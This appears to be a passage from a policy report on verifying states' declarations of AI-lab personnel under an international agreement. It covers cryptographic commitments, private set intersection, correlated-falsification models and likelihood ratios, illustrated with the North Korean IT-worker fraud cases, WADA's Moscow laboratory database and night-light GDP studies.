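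The verifier can't work backwards from the fingerprint to the entry. Without the random number, the verifier could put every plausible name and birth date through the formula until one produced the same fingerprint. To disclose an entry, the state reveals it along with the random number, and the verifier repeats the calculation. If even one letter has changed, the fingerprint will be completely different.

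Commitments also provide a fair way to draw the sample. Each side picks a number from 1 to 800 and seals it in an envelope, then both envelopes are opened. If the state picked 517 and the verifier 402, the sum is 919, and subtracting 800 gives entry 119. Neither side can steer the result, because each fixes its number before seeing the other's. They repeat this until they have 100 different entries.

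Suppose the state gives the verifier a cryptographic fingerprint of every entry on its staff list in January. In June the verifier learns of an engineer in an undeclared office and asks for her entry. If the state had listed her, it can reveal her entry and keep the others hidden. If it had not, it can't add her now. It could claim that she is listed and refuse to prove it, so the agreement should treat a refusal as if she were missing from the list. Researchers at Princeton suggested in 2019 that a state such as North Korea could declare its nuclear weapons this way and reveal the entries gradually.

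Sealing may also make an honest declaration more attractive. A state that fears for the 60 engineers could list them among 860 sealed entries, and the verifier would learn nothing about them unless it opened their entries. A random sample of 100 entries would include about seven of the engineers. But sealing also makes the list less useful, because the verifier can't read it to look for gaps.

A state can commit to a false entry as securely as a true one, so the cryptographic commitment proves only that the entry has not changed since January.

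### Comparing lists without revealing them

Private set intersection lets two parties find the names that appear on both their lists without showing each other the rest. In the common version, each name is represented as a number, and each party disguises it by raising it to a secret power. The order in which they do this doesn't matter, just as cubing a number and then raising it to the fifth power gives the same result as doing the two steps in reverse.

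Suppose the state has declared five people: Chen, Gupta, Li, Novak and Wang. The verifier has found Li, Wang and Okafor in old visa files and wants to learn which of the three the state declared, without telling the state whom it found.

1. Both sides turn each name into a number with the same public formula.
2. The state secretly chooses the power 5 and the verifier chooses the power 3. After every calculation they divide by 23 and keep only the remainder.
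3. The state raises its five numbers to the fifth power, shuffles them and sends them to the verifier.
4. The verifier cubes its three numbers and sends them to the state. The state raises them to the fifth power and returns them in the same order.
5. The verifier cubes the state's five numbers. All eight numbers now carry both locks, so the verifier can compare them.

| Name | Public number | State's list after its own lock | Verifier's list after its own lock | After both locks |
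|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | 2 | 9 | | 16 |
| Gupta | 5 | 20 | | 19 |
| Li | 7 | 17 | 21 | 14 |
| Novak | 11 | 5 | | 10 |
| Wang | 14 | 15 | 7 | 17 |
| Okafor | 19 | | 5 | 20 |

For Li, 7 cubed is 343, which leaves a remainder of 21 when divided by 23. When the state returns the verifier's three numbers as 14, 17 and 20, the verifier finds 14 and 17 among the state's doubly locked numbers but not 20, so it concludes that the state declared Li and Wang but not Okafor. It also learns that the state's list has three other people on it, but not who they are. The state learns only that the verifier asked about three people.

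With numbers this small, anyone could find the secret powers by trying them all. Real systems use numbers about 77 digits long, so trying them all is impractical.

In a larger check, the verifier could bring the names of 500 people it found through online profiles and learn that the state had declared 400 of them, without seeing the other 400 names on the state's list of 800. It would also know which 100 people to ask about before the state did. The agreement should limit how many names the verifier may bring, so that it can't test every engineer in the country. It should also require the state to use exactly the 800 entries it sealed in January, so that the state can't enter the whole population and make every name match.

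The method finds only exact matches. "Wang Wei" and "Wei Wang" produce unrelated numbers, and one wrong digit in a birth date also prevents a match. Passport numbers work better, as long as both sides have the same passport on file.

Governments have already used related methods on real records. In 2015 Estonian researchers linked ten million tax records to half a million education records to study whether students who worked were less likely to graduate on time, and the system kept the individual records encrypted throughout. Encryption may also ease the legal problem, because in September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that coded data are not necessarily personal data for a recipient who can't identify anyone from them. That reasoning doesn't cover the result of a comparison, since "Okafor is not on the list" is information about a named person.

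None of these methods can show that the state's data are true or complete. If the state leaves the 60 engineers off its list and they appear in no foreign file, private set intersection will report no discrepancy. The state supplies everything in the comparison except the verifier's own records, so the method depends on how well those records cover people the state wants to hide.

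## False records, and when agreement between sources counts as evidence

Comparing files can show that they agree, but not why. If the state's list, the payroll and the social insurance file all name the same 800 people, the list may be true, or one ministry may have edited all three. Agreement is stronger evidence for the list when it would be unlikely if the list were false.

### Multiplying the chances of evasion

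Harack and colleagues multiply the chances of evading independent checks, so a state with a 20% chance of evading one such check and a 5% chance of evading another would have a 1% chance of evading both.

Suppose the state has a 20% chance of falsifying each of three records without the verifier noticing. If the records are independent, its chance of falsifying all three unnoticed is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If one ministry can alter all three with a single order, the chance stays at about 20%, so checking the two extra records adds nothing.

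Most sets of records fall somewhere in between. Engineers face a similar problem with backup pumps in nuclear power stations. Three pumps rarely break down separately on the same day, but one flood can stop them all. A formula they use for this, the beta-factor model, splits each pump's chance of failure into a shared part and a separate part. Applied to records, the chance of falsifying all of them is approximately

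*bq* + ((1 − *b*)*q*)ⁿ

where *q* is the chance of falsifying one record, *n* is the number of records, and *b* is the share of *q* that comes from a shared cause, such as an official with access to every file. With three records, *q* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.5, the result is 0.1 + 0.001, or about 10%.

| Records | *b* = 0 (independent) | *b* = 0.1 | *b* = 0.5 | *b* = 1 (one cause) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
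| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 5.2% | 11% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 2.6% | 10.1% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 2.0% | 10.0% | 20% |

When half the risk is shared, going from three records to five barely changes the result. But if the verifier adds one foreign record that the ministry can't reach, and the state again has a 20% chance of getting round it, the figure falls from 10.1% to about 2%. A verifier that can add one more source should choose the one that has least in common with its existing sources.

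Nobody has measured *q* or *b* for staff records, so the table is useful only for comparing situations. The formula also makes the verifier's position look better than it is, because it treats shared failures as accidents, like floods, whereas a state that plans to cheat will look for a way to change all the records at once.

The same doubt applies to the personnel checks that Baker and colleagues describe as largely independent, because fear of the state could silence both whistleblowers and interviewees. Harack and colleagues assume that whistleblower programmes could help in fairly open settings, such as academic research in an open society, but not in militaries or secret government projects.

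### What agreement is worth

A likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence. Here it is the chance that the records would agree if the list were complete, divided by the chance that they would agree if the list were false. The verifier multiplies its earlier odds that the list is complete by this ratio to get its new odds.

Suppose the verifier initially sees a 20% chance that the state has left people off its list, which is odds of 4 to 1 that it hasn't. Suppose also that a complete list always agrees with the records once clerical errors are corrected, and that all three records agree with this list.

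| Who could have falsified the records | Chance of agreement if the list is false | Likelihood ratio | Remaining chance that the list is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody could reach more than one | 0.8% | 125 | 0.2% |
| Half the risk is shared | 10.1% | 9.9 | 2.5% |
| One ministry, with a 20% chance of success | 20% | 5 | 4.8% |
| One ministry, certain to succeed | 100% | 1 | 20% |

In the last row the verifier has learned nothing, even though 800 names match in three files.

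The ratio also depends on which claim the verifier is testing. A match with the laboratory's payroll is good evidence that the 800 people work there. But if the verifier suspects that the 60 missing engineers are on another organisation's payroll, the laboratory's payroll will match the list whether or not those engineers exist, so the ratio for that claim is 1.

These numbers can look more precise than they are. An article from NIST, the US standards agency, discusses whether forensic experts should give likelihood ratios in court, since jurors might decide differently if they heard 50 instead of 500. In the article, Christophe Champod, a forensic scientist at the University of Lausanne, says that transparency matters more, and that experts should explain where their data come from and why they judge them as they do. An inspectorate could follow that advice by publishing its assumptions.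 Governments will still disagree about the result, because they start with different levels of suspicion. A ratio of 10 would lower an ally's suspicion from 1% to 0.1%, and a rival's from 50% to 9%.

### Who could alter each record

The table sorts the records by who could change them after someone has created them, starting with the declaring state.

| Record | Who supplies the information | Who could alter it later |
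|---|---|---|
| Tax, wage and social insurance files | Employer | Declaring state |
| Claims for research tax relief | Employer | Declaring state |
| Public company register | Employer | Declaring state |
| Work permits issued by the declaring state | Employer and worker | Declaring state |
| Exit logs, and lists of people who need permission to travel | Declaring state | Declaring state |
| Its certificates for workers posted abroad | Employer | Declaring state |
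| Payroll and company accounts | Employer | Employer |
| Job advertisements | Employer | Employer or recruitment site |
| Credits on AI models | Employer | Employer, though readers keep copies |
| Payslips and tax forms that staff keep | Employer | Worker |
| Profiles on LinkedIn | Worker | Worker or LinkedIn |
| Profiles on Maimai | Worker | Worker, or Maimai on the state's orders |
| Foreign visa files | Worker, and her employer or university | The foreign state |
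| Foreign arrival logs | Worker's passport | The foreign state |
| Foreign tax and bank records | Foreign employer or bank | The foreign state |
| Patents filed abroad | Employer | Foreign patent office, though readers keep copies |
| Airline bookings | Worker or employer | Airline |
| Research papers | Authors, often with the employer's approval | Publisher, though readers keep copies |
| Old copies of online profiles | Worker | Data vendor |
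| Counts of software licences | Software supplier | Software supplier |

If China is the declaring state, the records in the first six rows are closer to one source than to six independent ones. The foreign records are the most independent, but they contain the least information about an engineer's current work. The government that holds them may also be the verifier, so in a dispute China could reasonably ask how it can know that an American visa file is genuine.

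The table doesn't show every dependence between sources. Revelio and the commercial databases of Chinese companies both draw on companies' own filings, so a figure bought from them can simply repeat the official one. A verifier should ask a vendor where it got each field before counting the vendor as a separate source.

Shared mistakes can also reveal copying. If an engineer was born on March 21 but both the payroll and the insurance file list March 12, the date in both files probably came from the same form. Clerks working separately rarely make the same mistake, so shared errors tell a verifier more than correct entries do about whether two files are independent.

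### North Korean workers on American payrolls

North Korea has deployed thousands of IT workers to get remote jobs under false, stolen or borrowed identities, according to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme*. American courts have sentenced several people who helped them.

| Person sentenced | Stolen identities | Companies deceived | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
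| Arizona woman, 2025 | 68 | 311 | $17 million |
| Oleksandr Didenko, 2026 | Not given | 40 | Over $1.4 million forfeited |
| Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, 2026 | At least 80 | More than 100 | Over $5 million for North Korea |

The Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme* gives the figures for Didenko, a Ukrainian who sold stolen identities to the workers, and its *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* gives those for the two Wangs. The Wangs' scheme ran from about 2021 until October 2024, and many of the companies were in the Fortune 500.

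The employers in these cases honestly reported the wages they paid. In the Arizona case, they reported much of the pay to the tax and social security offices under the names of the people whose identities the workers had used. The payroll, tax and social security records therefore agreed, but all three were wrong about who had done the work, because all three relied on the stolen identity that the worker presented when she was hired. The workers also used false websites, social media and job-site accounts, as the Justice Department has warned, so a matching online profile would have added little evidence.

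The Justice Department doesn't explain how investigators first noticed the Wangs' scheme, but much of the evidence it describes is physical. In October 2024, agents searched eight locations in three states and recovered more than 70 laptops and remote-access devices. The companies that supposedly employed some of the workers had no staff or operations. Searching tax files by person might also have helped. In the Arizona case, 68 identities were used to get jobs at 311 businesses, an average of more than four businesses per identity, and no single employer's payroll would show that pattern.

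A payroll match shows that a job and a person of that name exist. To show that the person does the job, a verifier has to meet her and compare her face or fingerprints with a record from before she was hired. Harack and colleagues call this combination compound verification, in which one check covers a known weakness in another. It differs from running several checks side by side in the hope that one of them works.

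These are only the schemes that investigators caught, so they can't supply a value for *q*. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, says the wider operation has reached an undetermined number of businesses. The comparison understates what a declaring state could do in that the state could enlist employers, whereas North Korea had to deceive them. But it also overstates what the state could do, because the North Korean workers relied on remote jobs, and an inspector can walk into a laboratory and ask to see the staff.

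### The Moscow laboratory database

The closest precedent for a state handing over altered records comes from sport. In 2018 the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) made readmitting Russia's national agency, RUSADA, conditional on receiving the authentic database of the Moscow laboratory that had tested Russian athletes. The Court of Arbitration for Sport's *CAS 2020/O/6689 World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) v. Russian Anti-Doping Agency (RUSADA)* (2020) describes what happened.

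| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2017 | A whistleblower gives WADA a copy of the database covering January 2012 to August 2015 |
| September 2018 | WADA readmits RUSADA and sets a deadline of December 31 for the data |
| November 28, 2018 | WADA makes a preparatory visit |
| December 17, 2018 | WADA's technical team travels to Moscow, and at least 450 backups disappear from the server the same day |
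| January 1–9, 2019 | Another 19,982 files and folders disappear |
| January 10–17, 2019 | WADA copies more than 23 terabytes of data |

The court found "deliberate, sophisticated and brazen alterations, amendments and deletions", made while the laboratory was under the control of Russia's federal Investigative Committee. Some removed signs of doping. Others changed messages between laboratory staff to make it look as though the laboratory's former director, who had exposed the doping, had been running an extortion scheme. WADA compared the messages in the two copies and found three that differed, ten only in the 2019 copy and 25 only in the whistleblower's.

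The court held that WADA had proved enough tampering without the early copy, mainly from traces on the laboratory's own computers. Forensic experts had recovered deleted files and found that somebody had set the system clock back by years while making changes. On one occasion that person tried to restore the date to January 8, 2019, but mixed up the day and month and set it to August 1. Recovered files also proved some of the changes to the messages. The court then used the early copy to corroborate the rest, because that copy had existed since at least October 2017.

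This caution was sensible, because nobody could fully trace where the whistleblower's early copy had been. RUSADA's expert objected that its reliability could not be verified. Sports Integrity Initiative's *The trouble with Ostarine* similarly criticized WADA for never explaining how it knew the copy was unaltered. WADA's experts replied that the copy matched files they had recovered from the laboratory. RUSADA could not examine the whole copy, because WADA withheld some of its files to protect a confidential witness.

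The laboratory's system administrator admitted changing the clock and deleting files, but said this was routine maintenance. Maintenance could well explain some deletions, but it is a much less likely explanation for hundreds of backups vanishing on the day the inspectors travelled, along with the logs that recorded the commands. This comparison is in effect a likelihood ratio, although the court put no number on it.

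RUSADA (2021) still strongly disputes the findings as one-sided and insufficiently proven, and complains that it was punished over data it never had access to. The court accepted that RUSADA had no control over the database and made no finding that it was responsible for the alterations, but held it liable because otherwise any signatory could blame another arm of its government. An AI agreement would need the same rule. If a security service edits a payroll file, the state should not be able to use the tax office's ignorance as an excuse.

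### Official growth and night lights

Government statistics allow a test on a larger scale. A government compiles its country's GDP, the value of what the country produces in a year, and may want to exaggerate it. Satellites record the country's brightness at night, which tends to rise as the economy grows and would be very hard for officials to fake.

Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared reported GDP with brightness at night in 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. He used democracies as the baseline, assuming that their figures are reliable. Suppose, for example, that in democracies a 10% rise in brightness usually goes with 3% more GDP. If autocracies report 4% more GDP for the same rise, either light relates to output differently there or somebody has inflated the figures. Martinez estimated that autocracies overstate yearly growth by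 about 35%, reporting growth of 2% as 2.7%, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the research, which has the same title.

The gap alone is weak evidence of manipulation, because autocracies differ from democracies in many other ways. An earlier version of the work, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (Martinez, 2017), therefore allows for differences such as urbanisation, electrification and the capacity of statistical offices. It also finds that the gap was larger in years of low growth, before elections and after a country lost its eligibility for foreign aid, which are times when a government gains more from exaggerating. If the gap came only from differences in street lighting, it would be unlikely to widen at those times.

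Critics have focused on the quality of the light data. The older satellites, which cover the years Martinez studied, recorded brightness on a scale from 0 to 63, so a city centre already at 63 could not appear brighter however much it grew. Light also seemed to spread beyond its source, and the satellites changed over time. Regan (2025) corrects for all three problems and finds that the adjusted data predict local development better in several low-income settings.

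Gibson, Alimi and Boe-Gibson argue in *Lost in Translation?* (2025) that economists often misunderstand how blurred the older satellite images are. Each reading covered about 25 square kilometres, compared with about half a square kilometre for the newer satellites, yet many papers describe the older data as accurate to one square kilometre. In one of their examples, on children's weight, the older data gave an estimated effect 1.5 times as large as the newer data.

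These errors matter most in studies of small areas, and Martinez compares whole countries. They could produce his result by themselves only if they were worse in autocracies and worse again before elections. A more basic limit is that his 35% is an average. It gives good reason to distrust autocracies' growth figures in general, but it can't prove that one country's figure for one year is false.

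Night lights are almost completely independent of the statistics office, but they measure brightness instead of GDP. Similarly, China can't edit a Japanese arrival log, but the log doesn't record an engineer's employer. A verifier could still look at incentives, as Martinez did. If an agreement allowed each laboratory 800 covered staff and most declared 790 to 800, while foreign suppliers' counts of software licences showed no such bunching, the verifier would have reason to look at those laboratories first.

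### What makes falsification harder

A copy from before the agreement is valuable because the state had less reason to falsify the record then. The Moscow case suggests two precautions. When the verifier makes a copy, it should calculate a cryptographic fingerprint of it that same day and deposit the fingerprint with a neutral body, so that it can later prove it hasn't changed the copy. It should also look for other evidence it can show the accused state, in case showing the copy would expose the person who supplied it.

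An early copy of the records does not necessarily deter tampering. WADA announced in November 2017 that it had the whistleblower's database, and the tampering took place a year later. A copy from 2026 also won't include anyone who joined in 2028, so regular copies held abroad, for example one each month, would stay useful for longer.

It also helps if the state doesn't know in advance which records the verifier will request, or when. The Moscow laboratory's custodians knew months ahead which data WADA wanted and when its team would arrive. If a state has falsified three of six records and the verifier picks two at random, the chance that both are false is 3/6 × 2/5, or 20%. If the state knows the choice in advance, it needs to falsify only those two. But surprise mainly works against states that start falsifying late, because a state that has kept false files from the first day already has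 them ready.

Sealed declarations have the opposite timing problem, because a false entry can go unnoticed until somebody opens the declaration. Harack and colleagues suggest that the delay before opening could be long at first and shrink gradually.

A verifier can also check whether old entries change. It could request the January 2026 payroll in March and again in September, then compare the two copies. Some changes are legitimate, such as late social insurance contributions that Chinese employers may pay, so the verifier needs to know how often entries normally change. If about 1% usually do, a payroll of 1,150 entries would have about 12 changes. The disappearance of 60 names would be hard to explain as routine corrections.

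### When honest records disagree

Records also disagree because of delays, job moves and clerical errors. If false entries are rare, most discrepancies a verifier finds will have innocent causes.

Suppose eight of the 800 declared entries are false. The verifier compares the list with three records. Each record fails to match 5% of the true entries, and each exposes a false entry 80% of the time. Assume for now that all the errors are independent.

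| The verifier queries an entry if it fails in | False entries queried, out of 8 | True entries queried, out of 792 | Share of queries that are false entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one record | 8 | 113 | 7% |
| At least two records | 7 | 6 | 56% |
| All three records | 4 | 0.1 | 98% |

Querying every discrepancy catches nearly all the false entries, but 113 honest engineers have to explain themselves. Querying only when all three records disagree spares those engineers but misses half of the false entries. When checking only one laboratory, a verifier can reasonably query everyone in the first row, as long as it doesn't treat a query as an accusation.

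Innocent errors can also share a cause. A new recruit may be missing from all three records, and an unusual name may cause all three searches to miss a match. If half of the 5% error rate comes from shared causes, the formula from the start of this section gives a 2.5% chance that a true entry fails in all three records. About 20 true entries would then fail in all three, and only about 17% of the entries in the last row would be false.

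Too little disagreement can also be a warning. If honestly kept files normally fail to match on 2% of entries, the chance that all 800 entries match at the first attempt is about one in 10 million. Somebody probably made one file from the other. That may be innocent, since copying the payroll is the easiest way to write a declaration, but the match is then no evidence that either file is accurate.

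Repeating the comparison later helps separate some of the innocent cases from the rest. Suppose the verifier repeats it after three months and the 121 queries in the first row fall to 30. Delay probably explains most of those that disappeared, but the state has also had three months to alter its files. The verifier should check the corrected entries against its earlier copies and start its interviews with the remaining 30.
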